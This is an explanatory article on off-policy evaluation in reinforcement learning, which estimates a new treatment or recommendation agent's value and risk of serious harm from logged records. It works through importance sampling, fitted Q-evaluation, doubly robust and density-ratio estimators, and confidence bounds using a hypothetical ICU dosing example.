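# Estimating an agent's risks before deployment with learned rewards and uncertain dynamics models

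## What does it mean to estimate an agent's risk before it acts?

Off-policy evaluation means using records of earlier decisions, made by people or another system, to predict how a decision-making system would perform. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Voloshin, Le and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the problem of estimating the value of a target policy using only historical data from a different policy. The problem comes up wherever software makes a series of choices about people and mistakes can harm them, as with drug doses in intensive care or the videos in a teenager's feed. Hospitals and platforms hold large records of past choices, and they would like to use them to estimate what harm a new system would do before deploying it. A regulator would want the same estimate and would also want to know how reliable it is.

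### The vocabulary of a decision process

Most of the terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions. For example, an agent might manage a hospital patient's treatment by choosing ten times between standard and intensive treatment. The state is the information that describes the patient at a given moment, such as blood pressure, laboratory results and earlier doses. The action is the treatment the agent chooses. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance, such as choosing intensive treatment with probability 30%. After each action the patient's condition changes, partly at random, and the dynamics are the probabilities of each possible next state given the current state and action. A reward is a number that scores what happened at a step. An episode is one patient's course from first decision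 to last, and the horizon is the number of decisions in it, here ten.

The return adds up the rewards of an episode. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes it with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. For the ten-step agent:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γ⁹r₁₀

If the horizon is short and known, γ can be 1. The value of a policy is its expected return, which is the average return over all the episodes it could produce.

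Textbook treatments usually assume a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Hospital records fit this assumption poorly. Zhao (2026) points out in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that these records are partial observations shaped by clinicians' behaviour, and that a recorded "action" may be an order for a drug that was never delivered.

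*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) applies these terms to the records of 19,275 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The data held 47 features per patient, in four-hour intervals. At each interval, the agent chose one of five levels of intravenous fluid and one of five levels of vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), giving 25 possible actions. An episode could last up to 20 decisions. The reward was zero until the end, then positive if the patient survived and negative otherwise.

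The imaginary agent is much simpler, so later sections return to it. In the records, clinicians chose intensive treatment 20% of the time. This is the behaviour policy, the rule that produced the data. The audit covers two new agents, a cautious one that would choose intensive treatment 30% of the time and a bold one that would choose it 80% of the time. Each agent's rule is a target policy, a rule being audited before it has acted on anyone. For simplicity, every policy applies its percentage independently at each of the ten steps, regardless of the patient's state. On average, a patient would receive two intensive treatments from the clinicians, three from the cautious agent and eight from the bold one.

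### Why not simply try it?

The direct way to learn a policy's value is to run it on many patients and average the outcomes. Gottesman and colleagues hold that nobody should experiment with patients' lives without evidence that the new strategy may be better than current practice, and their own results support this. The policies their algorithm learned tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill, so a live test would have withheld care from the people in most danger. In the records, most such patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. There were no untreated patients of the same severity to compare them with, so the algorithm rated an option that doctors rarely or never tried above one with known poor results.

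Trials are still necessary. Zhao orders the evidence for a medical agent in six levels, from formulating the problem to monitoring after launch. Estimation from records is the third level, below stress testing and any prospective study. It helps people decide whether a trial may begin.

Online platforms can test new systems on real users more readily. In an A/B test, a company assigns users at random to two versions of its system and compares what the two groups do. *On (Normalised) Discounted Cumulative Gain as an Off-Policy Evaluation Metric* (2023) lists the drawbacks: engineers must bring each idea up to production standard, results take days or weeks, and a poor policy may harm users' experience. That harm could be emotional, since *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014) reported that an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users had shifted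 people's emotions without their awareness.

A more serious case became public in August 2026. According to a confidential company document described in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About ‘depraved’ experiment* (Carville, 2026), TikTok switched off a safeguard against streams of similar harmful content for 10% of its US users, about 15 million people. They served as a control group so that the company could measure the safeguard's effect on daily active users and other core metrics. One of them was a 16-year-old whose account received thousands of videos about sadness, hopelessness and suicide, and who killed himself within a month of being assigned to the group. We cannot tell from one case whether the safeguard would have saved him. TikTok has said it is deeply committed to users' safety and well-being. Two senators asked the company, among other questions, whether it had carried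 out a risk assessment before the experiment, according to a summary of their letter in *Blackburn, Blumenthal Press TikTok for Intentionally Withholding Safety Features From Children* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026).

It is also harder to say what a risk assessment should count for a feed. A hospital record clearly shows whether a patient died, but a log of clicks does not record gradual changes in what a user wants or believes. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) observe that a recommender could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well on engagement. They argue that designers should estimate such shifts before deployment, using a model of users trained on past interactions. They demonstrated this with simulated users.

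### Four things an audit might deliver

An audit of the dosing agents could produce a ranking, an average value, a probability of serious harm, or an upper bound on that probability. Each supports different decisions, and much of the trouble with pre-deployment estimates comes from using one as if it were another.

Ranking the candidates helps a developer decide where to spend testing effort, and platforms commonly use rankings this way. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a notification system that automatically runs estimators on logged data and uses the results to choose which new policies to test online. A common measure of a ranking, one of several in *Offline Policy Selection under Uncertainty* (2020), is top-k precision, the share of the k best policies that appear in the ranking's first k places. A method can score perfectly on this measure even if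 every value it predicts is far too high, and the best candidate might still be worse than the clinicians. Kiyohara, Kishimoto and Kawakami (2023), in *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation*, add that the usual scores neglect the risk of running the shortlisted policies live. They propose a measure, adapted from portfolio finance, that weighs the return from a shortlist against that risk.

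An average value allows a comparison with present practice. That may be enough for a decision when the outcomes are small and reversible, like clicks or minutes of listening, but it is not enough in medicine. Suppose the return is 100 for a patient who recovers fully, 0 for one who leaves with lasting organ damage and −100 for one who dies. Under one hypothetical policy, 90 patients in every 100 recover, 6 suffer lasting damage and 4 die. Under another, 86 recover, 14 suffer lasting damage and nobody dies. Both policies average 86, so an auditor who saw only the average would call them equivalent.

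The tie also depends entirely on the scores somebody chose for death and injury. Zhao advises against encoding hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, because an optimiser can trade them away for gains elsewhere. If the reward is itself a learned scoring function, it adds another source of error. The average also covers a whole population, so it doesn't settle questions about subgroups or individuals. Parbhoo, Joshi and Doshi-Velez (2021), in *Generalizing Off-Policy Evaluation From a Causal Perspective For Sequential Decision-Making*, separate the usual question of whether new patients will do better under a changed treatment from the questions of whether women among them will and whether one particular patient would have survived.

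To estimate the probability of serious harm, the auditor must first specify the event, for instance death within 90 days. A hospital can then compare the estimate with the death rate under current care, weigh it against the expected benefit, or use it to plan how closely to monitor the first patients. However, the estimate does not show how much evidence supports it. An agent that has treated 100 patients without a death has the same estimated death probability, zero, as one that has treated 100,000 without a death.

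An agent's risk can be expressed as an upper bound on its probability of causing harm, with a stated confidence. In the simplest case, the agent has already acted and each episode either contains the harm or does not. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) uses a series of pass-or-fail trials to put a lower bound on a robot's probability of success. If success means "no death", then 100 episodes without a death give a 95% upper bound on the death probability of about 3%, and 100,000 give about 0.003%. The 95% means that if the procedure were repeated many times with fresh data, at least 95% of the bounds would lie at or above the true probability, provided that its assumptions hold. For an agent that has not acted, the auditor needs a comparable bound from other people's episodes, which is much harder to get.

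Only the bound can support a rule such as "no trial unless the risk of death is below 1%". Similarly, *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) argues that a user wants a lower limit on a policy's value that is correct at a confidence level fixed in advance, because a high prediction is insufficient. Where harm is severe, a deployment gate needs a bound on the harm itself. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls off-policy evaluation a natural "deployment gate", arguing that a narrow interval centred above the behaviour policy's value suggests safe deployment. This is too lenient because the interval concerns the average return, and the hypothetical policy with four deaths in 100 could pass with a very narrow interval. A bound on harm that is too high does not show that the agent is dangerous, since there may be too little data.

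### Measures of bad outcomes and kinds of uncertainty

Some audits summarise the worst returns an agent might get instead of measuring how often one named event occurs. Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, argue that safety-critical uses such as automated healthcare need such summaries because the expected return alone can be too limited a measure. The two most common are value-at-risk (VaR) and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), and *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives standard definitions of both. VaR at level α is the smallest return z for which the probability of a return of z or less is at least α. CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst α share of outcomes. These definitions treat low values as bad; writers who measure losses look at the high end instead. CVaR is also called average value-at-risk, tail value-at-risk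 and superquantile (*Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, 2026).

At the 5% level, both hypothetical policies have a VaR of 0, because fewer than 5% of patients die under either and the patient at the 5% mark is one with lasting damage. VaR doesn't measure how bad the outcomes beyond that mark are. The worst 5% under the policy with deaths consists of four patients at −100 and one at 0, so its CVaR is −80, while the other policy's is 0. *RACER* (2024), a study of fast robot driving, favors CVaR because it tends to represent risk better than VaR and is less pessimistic than the single worst case, which can be extremely noisy. A CVaR estimate is still uncertain, however, and needs its own confidence bound.

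These estimates involve two kinds of uncertainty. Chance (or "aleatoric") uncertainty is the variation that would remain even if the auditor knew the dynamics perfectly. For example, an auditor who knows that the death rate is 4% still cannot tell which patients will die. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data or knowledge, as when the records contain too few long courses of intensive treatment to show their effects. *SENTINEL* (2021) describes epistemic risk as vanishing as an agent learns more about the process it faces. This is less reassuring for an auditor with a fixed archive. More records from the same clinicians would mainly show what those clinicians already do, and no number of them would reveal an unrecorded cause of both treatment and death.

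### Three routes from logs to an estimate

An auditor can reweight logged episodes so that those resembling the target policy's behaviour count for more (importance sampling), or use the episodes to fit a function that predicts the target policy's future reward from each state and action (fitted Q-evaluation, or FQE). The auditor can also learn a dynamics model from the logs and run the agent inside it, producing simulated episodes called rollouts.

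All of these depend on coverage, the extent to which the logs contain the situations and actions that the target policy would produce. The logs cover the cautious dosing agent much better than the bold one. The cautious agent averages three intensive treatments per episode, and about 32% of the clinicians' episodes contain at least that many. The bold agent averages eight, and fewer than one in 12,000 of the clinicians' episodes contain that many or more, so a hospital with 10,000 logged episodes should expect to find less than one. The hospital would have records of about 20,000 single decisions to treat intensively, but almost no record of what happens when the same patient receives that many intensive treatments.

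## How can logged data describe an agent that has never acted?

The bold dosing agent has never treated a patient, but clinicians have sometimes made the choices it would have made and recorded the outcomes. Importance sampling, which reweights those records, tends to produce estimates that are right on average but vary widely. Fitted Q-evaluation, which uses the same records to learn to predict future reward, produces estimates that vary less but may have errors the auditor cannot detect.

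### Importance sampling

Suppose the agent would produce a certain course of treatment three times as often as the clinicians did. Counting each logged episode of that treatment three times corrects for the difference. Precup, Sutton and Singh brought this method, called importance sampling, to reinforcement learning in *Eligibility Traces for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2000).

To find the right weight, the auditor writes down the probability of an episode. Let b(a|s) be the probability that the behaviour policy takes action a in state s, and π(a|s) the same probability for the target policy. The patient starts in state s₁ with probability p(s₁), and P(s₂|s₁,a₁) is the probability of moving to s₂ after action a₁. Under the clinicians, an episode with two decisions has probability

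p(s₁) × b(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × b(a₂|s₂) × P(s₃|s₂,a₂)

Under the agent, the expression is the same with π in place of b. Dividing the agent's probability by the clinicians' gives the weight. The terms p and P appear in both, so they cancel:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / b(a₂|s₂)]

A ten-step episode has ten such ratios. The auditor therefore doesn't need to know how the body responds to treatment, because the response is the same whoever chose the dose. With n logged episodes, the estimated value is the average of each return G multiplied by its weight:

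V̂ = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + wₙGₙ) / n

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many datasets collected the same way would equal the true value. Each possible episode appears in the logs with its probability under the clinicians' choices, and the weight converts that into its probability under the agent's choices. The estimate can be biased if the agent would take an action that the clinicians never take, because the logs then contain no record to reweight.

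Many learned policies always choose the same action in a given state. Gottesman and colleagues point out that, for these policies, an episode keeps a non-zero weight only if the clinicians' action matched the policy's at every step.

### How much data the two dosing agents leave

The clinicians choose intensive treatment 20% of the time and the cautious agent 30%. Each intensive treatment in a record therefore multiplies the weight by 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and each standard treatment multiplies it by 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. For the bold agent, which chooses intensive treatment 80% of the time, the factors are 4 and 0.25.

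The average weight is 1 in both cases, but the weights vary by very different amounts. The usual summary of this variation is the effective sample size (ESS), roughly the number of equally weighted episodes that would be as informative as the reweighted data. Van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus (2026), in *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments*, give the formula

ESS = n × (mean of w)² / (mean of w²)

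For the cautious agent, the mean squared weight at one step is 0.2 × 1.5² + 0.8 × 0.875² = 1.0625. The steps are independent in this example, so the mean squared weight over ten steps is 1.0625¹⁰, or about 1.83, and the ESS is about 55% of the data. For the bold agent, it is 0.2 × 4² + 0.8 × 0.25² = 3.25 at one step and 3.25¹⁰, or about 131,000, over ten. The table shows the ESS of 100,000 logged episodes at different horizons.

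| Decisions per episode | ESS, cautious agent | ESS, bold agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94,000 | 31,000 |
| 3 | 83,000 | 2,900 |
| 5 | 74,000 | 280 |
| 10 | 55,000 | 0.8 |

The same archive supports a good estimate for one agent but provides less information about the bold agent than a single patient treated by that agent would. The hospital would need records of about 13 million episodes to match the information from 100 patients treated by the bold agent itself.

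These figures use the true averages of the weights. An auditor would normally compute the ESS from the sample, which would be misleading for the bold agent. A typical archive of 100,000 episodes would contain about seven episodes with eight intensive treatments, each with a weight of 4,096, and probably none with nine or ten. The formula would then give an ESS of about 30 instead of 0.8, because the sample lacks the episodes with the largest weights, even though 38% of the bold agent's patients would receive nine or ten intensive treatments. The average weight in such a sample would still be a warning sign, since it would be about 0.6 when it should be close to 1.

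### Reducing the variance

A simple improvement uses the fact that later decisions cannot affect earlier rewards. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that step. Writing ρₜ for the ratio at step t, the estimate from one episode is

ρ₁r₁ + γρ₁ρ₂r₂ + γ²ρ₁ρ₂ρ₃r₃ + …

It is still unbiased. For the bold agent, the reward at step three would have a mean squared weight of about 34 instead of 131,000. This would help a diabetes audit that scored blood sugar at every step. It doesn't help when the only reward is survival at the end, as in the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, because that reward is still multiplied by all the ratios.

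Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

V̂ = (w₁G₁ + … + wₙGₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ)

The result is a weighted average of the returns patients had, so it stays within their range, but it is biased. With only one logged episode, for example, the weight cancels and the estimate equals that episode's return whatever the target policy is. The bias shrinks as the data grow. Jiang and Li (2015) report in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers consider the step-wise weighted version the most practical estimator in the importance sampling family.

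Gottesman and colleagues saw the difference in their sepsis data. The return could only lie between −100 and 100, yet the unweighted estimates varied over a range many orders of magnitude wider. The weighted estimates looked reasonable. They warn against taking much comfort from this, because the failure of the unweighted estimates shows that the data are too sparse, and the weighted estimates use the same data. For the bold agent, the weighted formula would produce a plausible number from patients who mostly had seven or eight intensive treatments, with none to represent the patients to whom the agent would give nine or ten.

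Auditors can also cap the largest weights. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2025) describes how this reduces variance but biases the estimate away from what happened in the capped episodes. In a safety audit, those may be the episodes most like the agent's own behaviour.

### Fitted Q-evaluation

Fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) avoids multiplying ratios. A Q-function gives the expected future return if the patient is in state s, receives action a, and the target policy makes every later decision. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the value now equal to the next reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

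Q(s,a) = expected value of [ r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and the sum averages over the actions the target policy might take there. FQE, which Le, Voloshin and Yue introduced in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints* (2019), learns this function by repeated regression. For an agent with ten decisions it runs backwards from the end:

1. Set Q₀ to zero, since no reward follows the last decision.
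2. Take every recorded step (s, a, r, s′) with one decision left and compute the target y = r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q₀(s′,a′).
3. Fit a model, often a neural network, that predicts y from s and a. Call it Q₁.
4. Repeat for steps with two decisions left, using Q₁ to compute the targets, and continue back to Q₁₀.
5. Average Q₁₀ over the patients' first states, with actions in the target policy's proportions.

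When there is no fixed last step, the auditor refits the function to all the records on every pass until the function converges. With only one decision, FQE reduces to the direct method, an ordinary regression of outcome on patient and treatment.

FQE needs much less data than importance sampling because it can join pieces of different patients' histories. If one patient's record shows how intensive treatment leads from state A to state B, and another's shows how it leads from B to recovery, the fitted function can combine them even though no single patient went from A to recovery. This works only if the state contains everything from the past that affects the future. A patient who reaches B after six intensive treatments must have the same prospects as one who reaches it after none.

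The drawback of FQE is that its estimates are biased wherever the regression is wrong, which can easily happen where records are scarce. Suppose that organ damage begins after the seventh intensive treatment. The clinicians' patients averaged two, so a smooth curve fitted to their outcomes might keep rising past the seventh, giving the bold agent a high estimated value. That estimate would look ordinary, whereas importance sampling would at least produce enormous weights that reveal the lack of data.

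It is also hard to tell a good Q-function from a bad one. In most machine learning, the developer sets aside some data and checks the predictions against it. Here, the data don't contain the target policy's true return, so the auditor might instead compare Q(s,a) with the one-step target, r + γ Σₐ′ π(a′|s′) Q(s′,a′), and square the difference. Van der Laan and colleagues explain that this is unreliable because the squared difference includes both the error the auditor wants to measure and chance variation in the target, and that variation depends on which function the auditor is testing.

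Suppose a treated patient moves to a good state or a bad state with equal probability. The good state always leads to recovery, with a final reward of 100, and the bad state to death, with a final reward of −100. The correct function assigns the patient 0 at first, then 100 or −100. Its squared difference is 10,000 at the first step, because the move is random, and 0 at the second. A wrong function that also starts at 0 but assigns 50 and −50 to the later states has a squared difference of 2,500 at each step. Its total is therefore lower, 5,000 rather than 10,000, even though it halves the difference in value between recovery and death.

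Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* that developers use FQE to tune learning algorithms, but FQE has its own settings, such as network size and learning rate, that also need tuning. They also found that FQE's predictions often diverged, growing without settling, for policies trained with one popular method of learning from logs.

### Doubly robust estimation

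An auditor can use a fitted function for the bulk of the estimate and importance weights to correct its mistakes. For a single decision, the doubly robust estimate from one record is

V̂(s) + ρ × (r − Q̂(s,a))

where Q̂ is the fitted function and V̂(s) is its average over the target policy's actions. Suppose Q̂ predicts 60 after intensive treatment and 70 after standard treatment. For the bold agent, V̂ is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 70 = 62. A patient who received intensive treatment and scored 50 contributes 62 + 4 × (50 − 60) = 22. One who received standard treatment and scored 74 contributes 62 + 0.25 × (74 − 70) = 63. Plain importance sampling would have given 200 and 18.5, which are much further apart.

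The correction also removes the function's bias. If Q̂ is 10 points too high for intensive treatment, then V̂ is 8 points too high for the bold agent. One record in five shows intensive treatment, and those records have a weight of 4 and an average surprise of −10, so the average correction is 0.2 × 4 × (−10) = −8.

Jiang and Li extended this idea from single decisions to sequences by applying it at each step, working backwards:

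V̂_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ × (rₜ + γV̂_DR(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ,aₜ))

If the behaviour probabilities are known and the auditor fits Q̂ on separate data, the estimate is unbiased however poor Q̂ is. A good Q̂ reduces the variance. If the auditor must also estimate the probabilities, the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate as long as either the probabilities or Q̂ is right, which is why the method is called "doubly robust". If both are wrong, the estimate may not approach the true value.

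Jiang and Li tested the estimator on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley within 100 steps. It beat both plain and weighted importance sampling at all four levels of difference between the policies. Even a constant guess in place of Q̂ usually helped.

The medical results were less encouraging. Using a model fitted to their sepsis data, Gottesman and colleagues estimated the learned policy's value at about 50 to 70, although a value of 50 already implied that no patient would die. The weighted doubly robust estimate used such a model and retained some of its overestimation, which made the learned policy look better than the physicians. With weighted importance sampling alone, the apparent advantage was indistinguishable from noise.

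Researchers still report these estimates together. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) gives four for each policy: simulation in a learned model, FQE, weighted importance sampling and weighted doubly robust estimation. Disagreement between them is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence than it may appear because all four use the same records and the doubly robust estimate incorporates the FQE values.

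### Density ratios for long horizons

The weights explode because importance sampling compares whole histories. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) proposed comparing how often the two policies reach each situation, regardless of the route. The density ratio, or occupancy ratio, is

w(s,a) = d_π(s,a) / d_b(s,a)

where d_π is the share of time that the target policy spends in state s taking action a, with later steps discounted, and d_b is the corresponding share in the logs. The policy's value is then the average of w(s,a) × r over all logged steps, divided by 1 − γ. There is one ratio per step instead of a product of many.

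The logs don't contain these ratios, so an algorithm has to learn them. It uses a balance condition, which requires the time the target policy spends in a state to equal the time from episodes that start there plus the time from episodes that arrive from elsewhere. Van der Laan and colleagues use a recent method that fits the ratio by repeated regression, much as FQE fits values. They recommend discarding fitted ratios whose ESS is below 1% or 5% of the data. They also found that more accurate ratios did not consistently lead to more accurate estimates of a policy's value.

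Using density ratios requires the logs to contain every state and action that the target policy would reach, but not every sequence of them. This substantially reduces the amount of data needed if patients' conditions soon stop depending on what happened earlier. In the extreme case where treatment has no effect on later states, the bold agent's weights would be 4 and 0.25, and the effective sample size would be 31% of the actual one.

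This advantage disappears if harm builds up with each dose. The state must then include the number of intensive treatments so far, and by the tenth step few of the clinicians' patients have the counts that the bold agent's patients would have. In the dosing example the importance weight depends only on this count, so the density ratio at the tenth step equals the ordinary weight, and the mean squared weight is still 131,000. An auditor who left the count out of the state would get a much higher ESS, but the estimate could be badly wrong.

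*Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines a density ratio with a value function to get a doubly robust estimate, one that can be accurate even if only one of the two is.

### Limits that no estimator can avoid

Jiang and Li proved that some of the variance is unavoidable. They considered an auditor who assumes very little, treating the patient's whole history as the state, with a reward only at the end. Every unbiased estimator then has a variance of at least the sum, over all steps, of the mean of

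(product of the ratios so far)² × (chance variation in what happens next)

In the dosing example, suppose chance affects the final outcome equally for every course of treatment. The last term alone is then about 131,000 times the variance of one patient's outcome. With 100,000 logged episodes, no unbiased method could estimate the bold agent's value more precisely than letting the agent treat one patient and recording the result. A more precise estimate requires stronger assumptions about the patient, which risk bias.

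FQE needs more than varied data and a model that can represent the true Q-function. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) showed this in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* They assumed that d numerical features describe each state and action, that the Q-function of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of these features, and that the data vary as evenly as possible across the features. Under these assumptions, for any algorithm there is a decision process with horizon H on which it needs on the order of (d/2)ᴴ samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error. With 20 features and ten decisions, that is on the order of ten billion samples.

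If the agent made only one decision, ordinary linear regression would succeed on a modest dataset under the same assumptions. Over several decisions, each regression uses the previous one's output as its target, and errors can multiply with each regression. The proof needs only two actions and a number of states proportional to d × H, so the difficulty does not come from a large or unusual environment.

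Chen and Jiang conjectured in 2019 that a model able to represent the true Q-function would not be enough, even with a stronger kind of coverage called concentrability. Under concentrability, no policy reaches any state-action pair more than C times as often as the pair appears in the data. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues proved the conjecture in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). In their construction, C is at most 16, and the algorithm only has to choose between two candidate Q-functions, one of which is right for any given policy. It still needs a number of samples that grows with the cube root of the number of states. If each of the 47 features in the sepsis data had only three levels, there would be about 3 × 10²² states, with a cube root of about 30 million.

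The cause is what Foster and colleagues call over-coverage, in which the data include states that no policy could reach. These states create misleading patterns that the algorithm cannot distinguish from real ones. A second theorem covers data from real policies, where the misleading states are reachable but rare. The required sample size then grows with the number of states, exponentially with C, or exponentially with the horizon, whichever is least. Both theorems concern learning a good policy, but Foster and colleagues state that the construction extends to evaluating a policy.

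These are worst cases, and a particular hospital's problem may be far easier. But the theorems show that a flexible network and diverse data do not by themselves guarantee a reliable estimate. An auditor needs one of two stronger conditions. Either the target policy stays close to the behaviour policy, as the cautious agent does, or the class of functions satisfies completeness, meaning that whenever FQE computes targets from a function in the class, the function that best predicts those targets is also in the class. Foster and colleagues note that adding a single function to a class can destroy completeness, so using a larger network does not guarantee it.

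### The assumptions, and which of them data can check

Coverage is the easiest assumption to examine. An auditor can count how many patients received the treatments that the agent would choose, inspect the largest weights and compute the ESS, although a sample can overstate it. For a further check, the auditor can use the method in *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?* (Sun, Chan and colleagues, 2024), which trains several models to predict outcomes and examines their predictions for the target policy's actions. More data would help where the models disagree with one another, and more informative measurements would help where each model predicts a wide spread of outcomes. The method can identify groups of patients for whom an estimate is likely to be wrong, but it handles only single decisions.

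The behaviour probabilities may be known or estimated. A platform whose software chooses at random can record the exact probability of each choice. Clinicians leave no such record, so the auditor must fit a model that predicts their actions. Small errors in these predictions multiply over an episode. If the auditor put the clinicians' rate of intensive treatment at 25% instead of 20%, an episode with eight intensive treatments would get about a fifth of its correct weight for the bold agent. The medical study with four estimators mixes its fitted probabilities with 5% of purely random choice. With 25 possible actions, this would stop any single ratio from exceeding 500 but would introduce some bias. Auditors can test a fitted behaviour model on patients whose data were not used to fit it, but a model that is accurate on average may still be poor for the rare treatments that receive the largest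 weights.

The estimators also assume that no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. If a doctor treats a patient intensively because the patient looks grey and confused, and nobody records this, the records will associate intensive treatment with death even if it helps. The terms for the dynamics then no longer cancel, because the recorded state omits something that affected both the treatment and the outcome. Taufiq stresses that infinite data would not solve this. Gottesman and colleagues add that no statistical test on the records can confirm that they include every such factor, so the auditor has to rely on clinical knowledge. The problem does not arise when the logged decisions came from software that used only recorded information.

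Finally, the cancellation in the importance weight requires patients to respond to treatment under the agent as they did in the logs. An auditor can look for past changes by comparing old records with recent ones, and researchers are developing estimators that allow for change, as in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* (2025). But the logs cannot show future changes, including those the agent causes. For example, nurses might watch patients less closely once software sets the dose.

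### How accurate are the estimators in practice?

To measure an estimator's error, researchers need the target policy's true value, but ordinary logs don't contain the outcomes of actions that nobody took. *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) cites this as the reason synthetic and partly synthetic tests are standard. For instance, when Jiang and Li used real records of appeals to charity donors, they had to fit a simulator to the records and treat it as the truth. Benchmark results therefore come mostly from settings without hidden causes or changing conditions, and may overstate how well the methods work.

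In an early comparison, Voloshin and colleagues (2019) stress-tested estimators on deliberately varied tasks. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (Fu and colleagues, 2021) supplied target policies for simulated robots to go with existing datasets. Liu and colleagues (2025) produced candidate Q-functions by altering the gravity or random noise in a simulated hopping robot, rather than training them with FQE, which let them control exactly how wrong each candidate was.

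The most recent results are from van der Laan and colleagues in October 2026. They used Fu and colleagues' policies in 220 combinations of four simulated robots, five datasets of different quality for each robot, and eleven target policies. For each combination, they trained 60 versions of FQE and tested several methods of choosing among them. They divided each error by the gap between the best and worst policies for that robot. The better methods had an average error of about 0.6, compared with 0.73 for choosing by squared one-step error.

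An error of 0.6 is very large, since a guess halfway between the values of the best and worst policies could never be off by more than 0.5. Increasing the data used for selection from 3,200 recorded steps to 51,200 made almost no difference.

In a second experiment, the researchers improved coverage by picking one of the eleven policies at random to generate each episode, so about one episode in eleven came from the policy they were evaluating. The average error fell sharply, to about 0.09, probably because this mix limits the importance weights. With that share of episodes from the target policy, no correct weight can exceed 11, however long the episode, and the ESS cannot fall below an eleventh of the data. For the bold dosing agent, however, a hospital could only collect such logs by letting the agent treat patients.

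## Can logged data bound rare and severe harm?

A narrow interval around an agent's average return can be consistent with many deaths. Outcomes under the earlier policy, which had four deaths per 100 patients, were scored from −100 for a death to 100 for a full recovery. On that scale, replacing one full recovery per 100 patients with a death lowers the average by only two points, so an interval ten points wide leaves room for five extra deaths per 100 patients.

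An average of m limits the share of patients who can die to (100 − m)/200. To show a death rate below 1% from the average alone, an auditor would need an average above 98. The earlier policy that left 14% of patients with organ damage but killed nobody averages 86, so it would fail this test.

A simpler method is to change the score to 1 for an episode without serious harm and 0 for an episode with it. The policy's value is then its probability of avoiding serious harm, so an auditor who shows that this value is at least 99% has shown that the probability of serious harm is at most 1%.

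### Lower bounds with a guarantee

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, showed how to compute such a lower bound from logs. They scale each return to lie between 0 and 1 and average the weighted returns, as in ordinary importance sampling. A concentration inequality then limits how far this average is likely to exceed the true value. Hoeffding's inequality is a standard example. With probability at least 1 − δ,

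true value ≥ average − b × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of episodes and b is the largest weighted return that could occur. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With 100,000 episodes, the margin for the cautious dosing agent is 0.22, because its largest possible weight is about 58. The bold agent's largest weight is about a million, so its margin is about 4,000, which is useless for a value between 0 and 1.

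The inequality performs badly because the weights have a heavy tail: enormous values are possible but very rare. Thomas and colleagues reduce the problem by capping every weighted return at some level c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true value. If Y stands for the capped returns and V for their sample variance, then

true value ≥ average of Y − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)) − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n)

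The cap c should be low enough to keep the second term small but not so low that it discards too much of the average. The theorem requires a cap that does not depend on the data used to compute the bound, so the auditor chooses c using 5% of the episodes and computes the bound from the rest.

In a test on 100,000 episodes of Mountain Car, a simulated task with an underpowered car, the estimated value was 0.191. The largest possible weighted return was over a billion, but the largest that occurred was about 316. Hoeffding's inequality gave a lower bound of −5,831,000, while the capped version gave one of 0.154.

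The guarantee holds for any number of episodes if they are independent, the auditor knows the behaviour policy's action probabilities, and the world has not changed since the logging. But a useful bound can require a great deal of data. In a second test, Thomas and colleagues used a simulator fitted to visitors to a large company's website. The existing advertising policy averaged 0.0765 clicks per visitor over 20 decisions, and a new one averaged 0.086, about 12% more. With two million episodes, the lower bound for the new policy was 0.077, just above the existing policy's average.

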